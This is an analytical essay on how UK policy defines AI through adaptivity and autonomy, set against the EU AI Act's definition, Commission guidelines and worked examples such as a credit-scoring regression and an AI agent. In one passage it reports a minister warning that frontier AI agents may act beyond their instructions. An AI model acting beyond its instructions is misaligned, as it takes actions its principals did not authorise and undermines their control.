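# The UK's definition of AI by adaptivity and autonomy

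## Why the UK declined to fix a definition in 2022

No UK legislation gives a general definition of artificial intelligence (AI) that courts and regulators must apply in all contexts, although a few laws define the term for narrow purposes. In July 2022 the government instead named two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, to identify the systems its AI policy covers, and left each regulator to work out a more detailed definition for its own field. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) introduced this description, and a white paper restated it in March 2023. Lawyers who answer for the UK in Legal 500, a set of country-by-country legal guides, also report that there is no statutory definition and give the two characteristics instead.

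Neither characteristic has ever had legal force. The 2022 policy paper is a command paper, which a minister formally presents to Parliament. Parliament does not vote such a paper into law, and nobody can breach it. The department did not rule out later legislation, but none has followed. The law firm RPC, in *Part 1* (2026), noted in June 2026 that the UK had no standalone AI legislation and that the government had released no draft bill. The government still had no timetable for one on 2 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

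Sector regulators were responsible for applying the policy. These existing public bodies each oversee one field or one kind of law. For example, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical devices, and the Information Commissioner's Office oversees data protection.

### What a definition does in regulation

When a regulation applies to AI, its definition of AI determines its scope, meaning which systems or activities the rules cover. A company's duty to comply therefore depends on that definition. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett listed requirements for such definitions, drawn from EU and US law. These requirements give a fair idea of how definitions go wrong.

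A definition of AI can be too broad or too narrow. If AI means any system that can achieve goals in the world, the rules cover programs that play board games, which hardly need regulating. Researchers at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology criticised the EU's draft law as too broad in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), because they thought its wording would class almost all software as AI. A definition based on achieving goals can also exclude dangerous systems. Schuett gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, which would fall outside the definition because it fails to achieve its goals, even though it is exactly the vehicle a regulator should worry about.

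Definitions also go out of date, some faster than others. A definition that names particular techniques is easy to apply, since developers know how they built their system, but the techniques may fall out of use. A general definition in terms of intelligence or goals lasts much longer. Some that Schuett surveyed were decades old and still usable, but he found them so vague that it was hard to tell what they covered. He doubted that any definition of AI could meet all his requirements, and advised lawmakers not to use the term to define the scope of a regulation.

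### The three options

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had similar doubts. It saw little consensus among scientists or governments on a general definition of AI, and it compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, whose effects depend on how people use them. It then considered three ways to set the scope of a UK framework.

The European Union had chosen a "relatively fixed" definition in its 2021 draft of the AI Act. The department accepted that this helps when many countries have to harmonise their rules, but objected that a fixed definition does not capture the full application of AI or the regulatory implications, and that the "lack of granularity could hinder innovation". It gave no example, but a single definition that covers both a game-playing program and a tool for diagnosing cancer, for instance, may subject the game to rules that only the diagnostic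 tool needs.

This objection is stronger against a definition than against a law, because a statute can define AI broadly and then attach heavy duties only to dangerous uses. In a later revision of his paper, Schuett read the EU draft this way. He called its definition of AI an "empty shell" and found the real scope in the annexes, which listed techniques and high-risk applications. The department had a separate objection to that design. It thought a fixed central list of risks would soon be outdated and would not allow for seemingly similar applications that carry different levels of risk in different settings.

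The second option was to draw no boundary and let regulators decide case by case what counted as AI. The department accepted that this would be the most flexible option. But businesses and the public would have no consistent view of what was subject to regulation, and the courts might end up setting the scope through case law, differently in each sector. For example, a lender might dispute that its credit-scoring software falls under a financial regulator's rules on AI, while an employer disputes the same point about its recruitment software under another regulator's rules. Two judges would each have to decide what AI is from the facts of one dispute, and they might define it differently.

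This fear is slightly surprising in a country with a common-law tradition, where judges have always developed definitions. Schuett observes that common-law scholars tend to be more comfortable with this than their civil-law colleagues, and that some of them think courts would develop better definitions than legislators. He himself thinks that leaving the question to judges only changes who has to solve it.

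That remark also applies to the department's preferred third option, under which the government would set out the core characteristics of AI and regulators would "set out and evolve" more detailed definitions for their own sectors. Developers would get some certainty about scope, and the framework could still cover forms of AI that nobody can yet define. But regulators would have to do the hard part of defining AI, and their definitions could diverge as easily as those of judges. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, a report on a parliamentary hearing of February 2026, counts at least 13 regulators with remits that involve AI. The courts could also still shape the definition, because a judge hearing a challenge to a regulator's definition would not have to follow two characteristics from a policy document.

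One argument for the choice is that regulators can revise guidance quickly, whereas a court has to wait for a suitable case and Parliament has to find time to legislate. The department also hoped that regulators would coordinate, partly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which already brought together the bodies responsible for competition, data protection, communications and financial conduct. Another argument is that the loose wording does little harm for now. Legal definitions usually need to be precise because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, but the two characteristics impose no duties on their own. Their vagueness would become a serious defect only if Parliament attached obligations to them.

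### Regulating the use and not the technology

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport preferred the third option because it held that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". It concluded that a detailed, universally applicable definition was unnecessary. Its reasoning was roughly that the risk from an AI system depends mainly on where and how people use it, so rules should apply to uses. Most uses already have a regulator that knows the field, and on this view that regulator can decide what needs controlling there without a definition that also works for other regulators.

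Much existing law can be applied without a definition of AI. Equality law forbids discriminatory hiring whether a manager, a spreadsheet or a neural network sorted the applications, so a tribunal can decide the case without knowing what AI is. The legal scholars Casey and Lemley, whom Schuett quotes, make the same point about cars. They argue that the law needs rules against unsafe driving but doesn't need to decide whether a car with some autonomous features is a robot.

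If fully accepted, the argument would make the two characteristics unnecessary too. The department needed them because it was also proposing six principles specifically for AI, covering safety, security, transparency, fairness, responsibility and redress. A regulator that expects firms to make their AI explainable has to give them some idea of which software it means. The two characteristics describe the technology, not its use. Schuett sorts the sources of AI risk into how developers make a system, what people use it for and what it can do. In this scheme, adaptivity belongs mostly to the first group and autonomy to the third.

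This need not be a contradiction. Schuett recommends combining the groups, and gives the example of a rule for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and rely on one particular kind of machine learning. The UK scheme looks like such a combination, in which the government roughly describes the technology and each regulator specifies the use. On that reading, the premise shows only that the UK could do without a *detailed* definition for every sector, but it still needed some shared description.

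Systems that have no particular use when developers release them are a harder test. The department came close to the problem in 2022 with the example of a start-up whose customer-service platform runs on a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text that produces content from a short prompt). The start-up plans to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. The department said the relevant regulators could issue joint or coordinated guidance. That may well help the start-up, but it would not cover the firm that built the underlying model, which has not chosen any of those uses.

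By 2026 parliamentarians were pressing this point. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that the law does not target those who create and shape AI systems, and that developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that frontier AI, the most capable kind, can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs one task. In a Lords debate in June 2026, an extract of which was published by Westminster Brief, a speaker asked whether ministers would consider regulating at the point of development as well as the point of use.

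Ministers have largely kept to the premise. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Kanishka Narayan (2025) maintained that regulation of the "vast majority" of AI systems should apply where people use them. He took the same view of agentic tools, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. He repeated this in February 2026 in a second answer with the same title. "Vast majority" allows for exceptions, and the 2022 inference fails for those. A law that binds a model's developer before anyone has chosen a use for the model must identify it by its technical features or abilities. Even so, the law would have to define only that class of model, not AI as a whole. The department was probably right that the UK could manage without a universal definition, but the focus on use only partly explains why.

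### Two characteristics for two regulatory problems

The department chose its characteristics by looking for features that create problems existing regulation may not be fully suited to address, not by asking what intelligence is. It listed each characteristic with the problem it creates.

The department called the first characteristic "adaptiveness", renamed "adaptivity" in 2023, and linked it to the problem of "explaining intent or logic". Developers train AI systems on data, once or continually, and the systems then work from patterns that people often cannot easily discern. A system can therefore count as adaptive even if it stops learning after its release. When an ordinary program refuses a loan, it applies a rule that a person wrote, perhaps a minimum income, and that person can be asked to explain it. When a trained system refuses one, the developer chose the data and the training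 method, but the training produced the pattern behind the refusal, and there may be no author who can explain it. Errors in the data can also carry over into the results. The department thought this most serious for decisions about a person's health, wealth or long-term prospects, and wherever people expect a justification in plain terms, as in a legal dispute.

The second characteristic was autonomy, which the department paired with the problem of "assigning responsibility for action". Some systems make decisions without a human's express intent or ongoing control; the department's examples were playing a video game and navigating public roads. People normally look for intent and control when deciding who should answer for an act, and both may be missing when such a system makes a decision. One of the six principles addresses this by requiring that legal liability always rest with an identifiable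 person or company, never with the system.

Choosing characteristics this way has an advantage over defining intelligence, because a regulator who finds one of them in a product knows what to ask about. But the characteristics are easy to mistake for a measure of danger. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge described them as two axes for judging whether an AI system presents a risk and so needs closer regulation. The department used them to set scope and expected regulators to set risk thresholds separately. It also wrote that the "combination" of the two demanded a bespoke response, but did not explain how to treat a system that has only one.

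### The self-driving car and the language model

One of the department's two worked examples, the control system of a self-driving car, fits the characteristics well. In the department's account, the system is adaptive because it uses computer vision and learns repeatedly from real-time driving data, building a model of the road and of what to do in given circumstances. It is autonomous because it directly controls the car's speed, motion and direction. The department listed three regulatory implications. Adaptivity makes it hard to tell how the car decides, which leads to public distrust. Autonomy makes it unclear who is liable after an accident, and the department noted a Law Commission recommendation that would shift responsibility from the driver towards manufacturers and operators. The third implication, the risk that the car meets something unfamiliar, seems to need both characteristics,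 because the system has learned from past driving and no human is steering when it meets a situation that learning doesn't cover.

Cars also show that a definition can be much more exact when it covers a single field. Engineers already had a technical standard with six levels of driving automation, and Schuett records that policy makers in the US and the EU had adopted it. No definition of AI in general is as precise, and this contrast is some of the best evidence for leaving the detail to each sector.

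The other example was a transformer language model, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, used to produce text or images. The department considered it adaptive because it has a very large number of parameters (internal values set during training), often derived from data on the public internet. It considered the model autonomous because it generates output automatically, with almost no detailed instruction or ongoing oversight from the user. The implications it listed were privacy and security concerns because others might infer the training data, harmful or inappropriate content, and the reproduction of biases and stereotypes.

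The example's account of autonomy is weak. A model that answers a prompt with a picture has taken no action in the world. None of the listed concerns is about assigning responsibility, which is the problem the department had linked to autonomy, and two come directly from the training data. The 2022 description seems to treat a language model as an adaptive system, with a little autonomy added to complete the table.

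Later systems have made the classification more convincing, because developers now build agents on language models that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons in October that frontier AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own, and that the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which they act beyond their instructions. In 2022 the department had asked who would be responsible for such an incident in the case of the car, but it left this question out of its entry on the language model.

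## What the 2023 white paper says, and what its wording covers

On 29 March 2023 the government restated the two characteristics in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had taken over AI policy and published the paper, wrote that it had "defined AI" by reference to them. In 2022 its predecessor had offered the same characteristics in place of a universal definition. The new wording was stronger but had no legal force. The department noted that its terms were "not intended to be legal definitions" and kept the option of changing its approach.

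Not everyone accepted this as a definition. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government "specifically declined to define AI". The House of Lords Library (2023), briefing peers for a debate that July, wrote that AI had no single agreed definition and described it broadly as computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Anthony, in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, treats the two characteristics as a working definition in soft law (official guidance without binding force), which is probably the most accurate label.

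### The wording

The department wanted a "common understanding" of AI, and it kept the 2022 reasoning for choosing these two characteristics.

Adaptivity still covers systems that developers train "once or continually" and that work from patterns people often cannot see. The department wrote that, through training, such systems often develop "new forms of inference not directly envisioned by their human programmers". Autonomy still refers to decisions made "without the express intent or ongoing control of a human", and the department attributed it only to some AI systems. The department said the two together can make outputs hard to explain, predict or control.

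Most of this repeats the 2022 description, but in 2023 the government wrote of responsibility for outcomes. In 2022 it had linked autonomy to "assigning responsibility for action", as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government calls for evidence on light touch approach to regulating AI* records. The new wording fits language models better, because a paragraph of text or a picture is an outcome even if nobody would call it an action. The department also replaced the example of a self-driving car with a customer service chatbot, an automated healthcare triage system and a text-to-image generator, all of which produce information or images rather than physical movement.

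### Why the department saw no need for a rigid definition

The department defined AI by what systems can do partly because it hoped to "future-proof" its framework against "unanticipated new technologies that are autonomous and adaptive". Taken literally, this is circular, since any definition covers the future technologies that meet it. In effect, the department was predicting that the next technologies to need special regulation will also learn from data and work without close human direction.

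*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well such predictions hold up. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, policymakers pushed to modify legal definitions of AI that rested on capabilities, to make sure they covered the new systems. Definitions of an "automated decision system", which depend on the effect of a decision rather than the technology behind it, needed no update. The UK characteristics describe capabilities, so this is weak evidence against them. But the government had published them before ChatGPT appeared and was able to keep them afterwards, with a chatbot as its first case study. That is a good result, though they had been in use for less than a year.

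The department's other reason for avoiding rigid legal definitions was that it planned no "blanket new rules for specific technologies", such as facial recognition or large language models. This shows only that it did not have to define those technologies. Whether it needed a precise definition of AI depends on the consequences of counting a product as AI, and there were very few under the 2023 framework. Regulators would apply five principles (the 2022 list of six, revised and partly merged) through their existing powers. The department warned that a regulator that tried to enforce a principle beyond its remit might face a legal challenge.

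The argument therefore works for the framework as it stood, but less well for two further steps that the department raised in the same document. First, the department expected, when parliamentary time allowed, to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the framework worked without one. Second, it asked in its first consultation question whether requiring organisations to make clear when they are using AI would improve transparency. That requirement would apply to AI as such, and a firm could not comply without knowing whether its software counted as AI.

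### What respondents told the government

The department also relied on the responses to the 2022 policy paper, which it summarised in an annex. Over ten weeks it received more than 130 responses, from start-ups, large technology companies, researchers, regulators, lawyers and unions among others, and it met 39 stakeholders. "A number of" respondents praised the description of AI, and respondents largely considered the characteristics fit for purpose. Some objected that the definition was not "user-friendly" on its own. Many thought a more specific definition would be difficult to write, and some thought it would be unhelpful. Still, there was "clear appetite" for detail on how regulators would keep the definition coherent within and across sectors. Respondents also suggested use cases to illustrate what was in scope, and the department appears to have included the three case studies in response.

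This is fairly weak evidence of approval. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was summarising reactions to the government's own proposal, and it did not report how many respondents held each view. None of the six questions in the 2022 call for views asked about the characteristics, so anyone who commented on them did so unprompted. The main text of the white paper condensed the praise to the statement that the approach was "widely supported". The 2023 consultation had no question about the definition either.

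In response to the concerns, the department said that a single definition and a central risk framework would give certainty, but that in a fast-moving field it preferred the agility of letting regulators refine definitions. It promised to monitor how regulators interpreted the characteristics and to use new central functions to find conflicts or gaps between their definitions.

This is a reasonable reply to the demand for one definition across all sectors, because a medicines regulator and a financial regulator may well need different detail. But the trade-off does not justify unclear wording in the part that all regulators share. For example, the department could have stated whether a system must have both characteristics, without losing any agility.

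### Both characteristics, or either?

The white paper's note on terminology most clearly supports reading the definition as requiring both characteristics, because it uses "AI" to mean products and services that are "adaptable" *and* "autonomous". The references to technologies that are "autonomous and adaptive", and to the combination of the two, support the same reading. Nuthi's *An Overview of the UK’s New Approach to AI* quotes the definition with "and", and *The UK’s approach to AI*, by the law firm Allen & Overy, attributes the regulatory problem to the combination.

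The lawyer Frears writes in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation (UK)* that the government defines AI as technology with "either" characteristic "or both". Her reading has some basis in the white paper, where the department linked each characteristic to a separate problem that can arise without the other. The department also wrote that *some* AI systems can make decisions without human intent or control, which implies that others cannot. If autonomy were essential, those other systems would not be AI.

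The sentence about training doesn't contain the word "some", so one could argue for a compromise in which every AI system is adaptive and many are also autonomous. This fits the main definition better than the other two readings, but it contradicts the terminology note. The note is the only place where the department stated what the term "AI" means, so it is safer to read the definition as "and", requiring both adaptivity and autonomy. How much this matters in practice depends on how easily a system can qualify as autonomous.

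### How low the bar is

The case studies in the white paper suggest that the bar for autonomy is very low. A system seems to need only to produce an output whose content no person specified. The triage system, for example, estimates the likely causes of a patient's symptoms and recommends treatments, "either to a medical professional or straight to a patient". When it advises a clinician, the clinician makes the decision, so on an ordinary reading the tool has decided nothing. The white paper nevertheless lists the recommendation under autonomy. It also treats the image generator as autonomous because the user does not oversee how the picture is drawn.

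This differs considerably from the older use of the word "autonomy". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of published definitions, found that early ones focused on independence from human supervision. In 2019 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, referred instead to "varying levels of autonomy", which made autonomy a matter of degree. The UK department also recognised degrees when it explained its accountability principle, writing that AI systems can operate with "a high level of autonomy". However, its definition includes no scale or minimum level of autonomy.

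The threshold for adaptivity is clearer. "Once or continually" means that a single round of training is enough, even if the system never changes after release. The terminology note refers readers to the main definition for the meaning of "adaptable", so the word need not carry its everyday sense of something that keeps adjusting. The patterns don't have to be obscure, and the system doesn't have to be capable of new kinds of inference, because the department qualified both statements with "often".

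If one round of training makes a system adaptive, and producing an unscripted output makes it autonomous, almost every trained system has both characteristics, so the dispute over "and" and "or" hardly matters for machine learning. The Law Gazette came close to this conclusion at the time. It called both attributes an inevitable consequence of how developers design machine-learning systems, unlike earlier generations of AI, which people programmed with fixed rules. The department described machine learning as only a subset of AI and expected the definition to cover any other system with these characteristics, though it is hard to think of one. Researchers have long considered expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, to be AI, but the definition excludes these systems.

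### Four systems

A benefits calculator whose programmers wrote every rule by hand is outside the definition. Nobody trained it, so it is not adaptive. Even if it issues awards overnight with no official watching, it is not autonomous on the most natural reading of "without the express intent or ongoing control" of a human, which is that a decision must lack both. The programmers expressly intended the results that their rules produce. To bring the calculator within scope, a reader would have to accept Frears's "either" and also hold that a lack of ongoing control is enough for autonomy.

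The *credit-scoring regression* is the hardest of the four cases, but it is probably in scope. It is a formula that gives a weight to each fact about an applicant, and a computer sets the weights from records of past loans. Suppose a lender trained it once, and a member of staff approves each decision. It counts as adaptive under the wording, although the reason for caring about adaptivity is weak here, because anyone with access to the formula can read the weights. If the approval is more than a formality, the system makes no decision without human control, and a strict reader would exclude it as not autonomous. But the triage tool counts as autonomous even when it only advises a clinician, and by the same reasoning the regression does too. The department also gave a biased tool for assessing loan applicants as an example of AI risk, without mentioning the type of model or any human approval.

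That seems the better result, because human approval can be a formality. The legal charity Public Law Project (2023) warned that officials may rubber-stamp a computer's score, partly through automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. It was discussing Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Computer Weekly reported that the UK's data protection regulator asked the government to clarify how its AI framework would interact with that article. Without that clarification, a lender's software could count as autonomous under the policy even though the lender's decisions are not solely automated in law.

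The *customer-service chatbot* is in scope if it runs on a language model, since the department used that example. Such a chatbot has learned statistical patterns of speech from huge datasets and answers customers with little human oversight. But many companies also call a menu of scripted replies a "chatbot", and that kind is in the same position as the benefits calculator, even if a customer cannot tell the difference.

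An *AI agent* that carries out multi-step tasks is the easiest case to classify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes agents that send emails, execute transactions and modify databases, then evaluate the results and adjust their plans. Such an agent is adaptive because developers trained the underlying model, and it is much more autonomous than the triage tool. The definition gives regulators no way to express that difference, and it puts the agent in the same category as the regression.

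AI agents are also evidence for the department's view that autonomy creates a distinct problem. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulators assume the firms they supervise have knowledge and control, but that with these systems both often lie elsewhere in the supply chain. The Law Commission (2025) suggested that civil or criminal liability for the acts or omissions of AI might need a separate law reform project. The 2023 wording covers agents as systems for which responsibility is hard to assign, but it does not help to determine who is responsible.

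### Objections to the wording

Frears thought the framework might be too broad for small applications such as chatbots, and not broad enough for generative AI that finds new ways to deploy itself. The department had an answer to the first concern, which was that being in scope should not determine how strictly a regulator treats a product. It wrote that a clothing retailer's chatbot should not face the same regulation as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. The second concern is more convincing as a complaint that the framework would do little about generative AI than as a point about scope, since the framework covers both the image generator and the language-model chatbot.

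Another objection is that firms cannot predict how regulators will treat them. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) argued that nobody can catalogue every context in which people use AI, and that this uncertainty might deter the innovation the government wanted to encourage. Allen & Overy expected that firms overseen by several regulators would hope for consistent interpretations.

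In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) describe adaptivity and autonomy as a way to set limits on what counts as AI without being overly prescriptive. They see flexibility as a strength of the UK's approach and compare it with the EU's draft law, which legislators were already having to revise because of large language models and which would be harder to change once passed. They add that guidance protects people only as well as the legislation beneath it, a condition the government tended to leave out. Flexibility addresses the worry about outdated rules, but it doesn't help a firm that wants to know today whether its regression is AI.

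The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies data and AI, warned that the government's plans would leave AI "only partially regulated", according to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. It was criticising how responsibility is divided among existing regulators, which a better-worded definition would not have fixed. The white paper gives the example of legal services regulators, which oversee only six kinds of legal activity. An AI system could therefore write wills or contracts without coming under them. Such a system could be clearly adaptive and autonomous and still have no legal services regulator to apply the principles to it.

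The exclusion of rule-based automation is a more serious problem for the definition. Public Law Project asked for public-sector rules that cover both AI and automated decision-making, though it did not present this as a criticism of the two characteristics. One of its examples was Robodebt, an Australian government system that raised debts against welfare recipients until legal challenges stopped it. Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income. This is arithmetic and involves no training, so the UK definition would probably not cover it.

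The best reply is that hand-written rules do not create the two problems the definition addresses, because someone can explain the rule and someone is responsible for writing it. Existing law also applies whatever the technology. Public Law Project itself calls data protection, equality and human rights law, and public bodies' duty to give reasons, "crucial, albeit imperfect" safeguards.

But a claimant can use those safeguards only after finding out that a system exists and what its rules are. The charity had identified more than forty automated tools in government, and had uncovered most uses through laborious research, including freedom of information requests. A simple rule that an authority keeps secret is as opaque to the person affected as a neural network. The legal protection may also have weakened. Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform*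 criticised the Data (Use and Access) Bill for requiring human involvement in significant decisions only when they use certain sensitive data.

Disclosure has improved since then. In 2023 Public Law Project complained that public bodies did not have to use the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing details of algorithmic tools. The standard has been mandatory across central government since 2024, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), and it covers tools that significantly influence a decision with public effect or that interact directly with the public. A benefits calculator can meet that test without being AI. This suggests that the government can deal with harmful rule-based systems through separate rules on automated decisions, without widening its definition of AI. However, the standard places no duty on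 private lenders or employers that use hand-written rules, so the gap remains for them.

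## How the EU AI Act defines AI, and where the two differ

The EU definition that the UK objected to in 2022 was a draft, and legislators replaced most of it before the AI Act became law in 2024. The final text is closer in wording to the UK's description because it includes "autonomy" and "adaptiveness", but adaptiveness in the Act is a different property from adaptivity in UK policy.

### From a list of techniques to a general definition

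In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to define an AI system as software that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by humans, and that was developed using at least one technique from an annex. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and a third group of statistical, search and optimisation methods. The third group helps explain why critics thought the draft covered almost all software.

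This definition was less fixed than the UK department suggested. Draft Article 4 would have let the Commission update the annex by delegated act, a procedure for amending less essential parts of a law without passing a new one. Salvatore Scalzo, a Commission official, wrote in slides on the draft that the definition should be neutral enough to cover techniques nobody had developed yet. He added that the list would provide legal certainty and might need adapting over time.

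But the Commission could add only techniques similar to those already on the list, and it could not change the rest of the definition. Italy pointed out in its comments on the draft, which appear in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), that some chips perform tasks such as biometric recognition entirely in hardware. A definition limited to "software" might miss these chips, and the Commission could not have fixed that by updating the annex.

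In December 2022 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, narrowed the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) welcomed the change and described it as making the law better targeted. The Council also required that a system have "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve its objectives, according to *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (Wilson Sonsini, 2022).

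A year later the Council and the European Parliament agreed to align the definition with the OECD's, as eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* reports. The OECD's definition, revised in November 2023, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives. The Act repeats this wording almost exactly, although the Council had already used the idea of inference in 2022.

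The OECD put autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, which only notes that AI systems vary in both. EU legislators moved them into the definition itself, where only autonomy is a requirement, though the wording makes adaptiveness look like one too.

### Article 3(1), element by element

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" with "varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system must have explicit or implicit objectives, and must infer from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides this definition into seven elements. The European Commission approved the guidelines in draft in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court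 of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Several elements of the EU definition exclude very little. "Machine-based" covers hardware as well as software, which answers Italy's objection, and the Commission extends it to quantum computers and biological systems that can compute. Objectives no longer have to be defined by humans and can be implicit in the training data, which suits language models. The listed outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A virtual environment that outputs can influence can be as little as a flow of data.

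The Act requires autonomy, but the requirement is easy to meet. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". On the Commission's reading, a system has this if it produces an output that nobody exactly specified, even if a person typed in the input. The case studies in the UK white paper imply nearly the same low threshold.

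Under the EU AI Act, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the Commission takes "may" to mean that a system can be AI without being adaptive. Recital 12 describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change while in use. The same input can therefore later produce a different result.

Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends mostly on inference. Engineers often use the word for running a finished model on new input, but the Commission also applies it to how developers build the system. A system qualifies if it derives a model or algorithm from data, as in machine learning, or if it reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded. Recital 12 contrasts such systems with those based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

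### The software that the Commission excludes

The Commission also describes kinds of software that fall outside the definition. One is basic data processing, which covers database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. Another is classical heuristics, or problem-solving rules of thumb. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax, which searches ahead assuming that the opponent will choose the best reply. Simple prediction systems also fall outside the definition, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

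The remaining exclusion is for systems that improve or approximate mathematical optimisation. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression here, and its examples include machine-learning models that speed up weather simulations or allocate satellite bandwidth. It accepts that such models can infer but considers that they do not go beyond basic data processing. It treats many years of use as one sign of this.

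Some of this is hard to support from Article 3(1). The Commission concedes that a simple prediction system may technically rely on machine learning but excludes it "due to its performance", although the Act sets no minimum level of performance. A method's age also has no bearing on whether it infers. The guidelines are inconsistent about software that nobody trained, too. They count search methods as AI techniques but exclude minimax, which is a search method. They give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

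The law firm Matheson complained in *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”* that the guidelines did not provide the legal certainty businesses had hoped for. Another firm, Reed Smith, found them helpful in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, but said they lacked a practical method for organisations to assess their own position precisely. Both firms were criticising the guidelines generally, and the Commission's answer is that no exhaustive list is possible. That answer is fair for unusual products but weak for regression, one of the most common statistical methods in use.

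### Adaptiveness is not adaptivity

"Adaptive" has different meanings in UK policy and the EU AI Act. Suppose developers train a spam filter on emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, then release it and never change it. That training alone makes the filter adaptive in the UK sense, but it is not adaptive in the EU sense because its behaviour stays the same in use. It is still an AI system under the Act because it infers, and the Commission uses a spam filter as an example. If the filter kept learning from messages that users marked as junk, it would be adaptive in both senses and would still be an AI system under the Act.

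A firm that knows only the UK term could easily read "adaptiveness after deployment" in the Act, note that its model is frozen, and wrongly conclude that the Act doesn't apply.

The closest EU counterpart to the UK's adaptivity is the part of inference that concerns deriving a model from data. Both concepts distinguish trained systems from those whose behaviour a programmer wrote out. The two definitions differ on expert systems, which the EU generally includes and the UK wording leaves out. The UK was concerned with systems whose logic is hard to explain, whereas the Commission, according to Scalzo's slides on the 2021 draft, aimed to cover all AI, including "traditional symbolic AI", which manipulates rules and facts.

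### The same four systems under EU law

| System | UK policy | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits calculator with hand-written rules | Outside | Outside, unless built as an expert system |
| Credit-scoring regression | Probably inside | Unclear, but probably inside |
| Customer-service chatbot on a language model | Inside | Inside |
| AI agent | Inside | Inside |

The benefits calculator is outside the EU definition because people wrote all its rules and it only executes them. An agency could instead put the benefit regulations into a knowledge base and use a separate program to draw conclusions from them. That version might well be AI under the Act while remaining outside the UK definition, even if both versions gave claimants identical awards. The EU definition would not cover all harmful rule-based systems. Robodebt's income averaging, for example, would probably count as basic data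 processing.

The *credit-scoring regression* is again the hardest case. It should qualify under the Act's wording, because a computer derives the weights from past loans and the output is a prediction about the applicant. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it doesn't. They mention logistic regression, a standard method for credit scores, and lenders have used it for decades. But the passage is about mathematical optimisation, and it may exclude only systems that speed up or approximate regression, not every regression model.

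Whether the definition covers the regression matters a great deal to lenders, because Annex III of the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. It would be odd for legislators to single out credit scoring and then exempt one of the most common ways of doing it, so a court that read the definition together with the annex would probably include the regression. Lenders cannot be sure of that today.

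The Commission names language models as AI, while a chatbot that only offers a menu of scripted replies fails both the EU and UK tests. An *AI agent* easily meets the EU definition. Revising its plan halfway through a task does not by itself make it adaptive in the EU sense, because the underlying model may stay the same, but it qualifies as AI either way. Like the UK's definition, the EU's does not separate the agent from much simpler systems, but the Commission expects providers to consider the level of autonomy when they design human oversight.

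### What follows from the label

In the EU, unlike in the UK, most of a binding law can apply to a system only if it meets the definition of AI. Even so, the Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements, because most duties depend on further categories: prohibited practices, high-risk systems and a few systems that need transparency. These categories mostly describe uses. Scalzo's slides summarised the draft as "No regulation of the technology as such, but of concrete high-risk use cases", which is very close to the UK's 2022 slogan.

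For the agent, the duties depend on its job. There may be almost none for one that books meeting rooms, while one that screens job applicants is high-risk. The chatbot's provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. If the credit-scoring regression is an AI system, the high-risk duties will apply to it from 2 December 2027. Legislators postponed these duties from August 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments whose final text the Council of the EU (2026) published.

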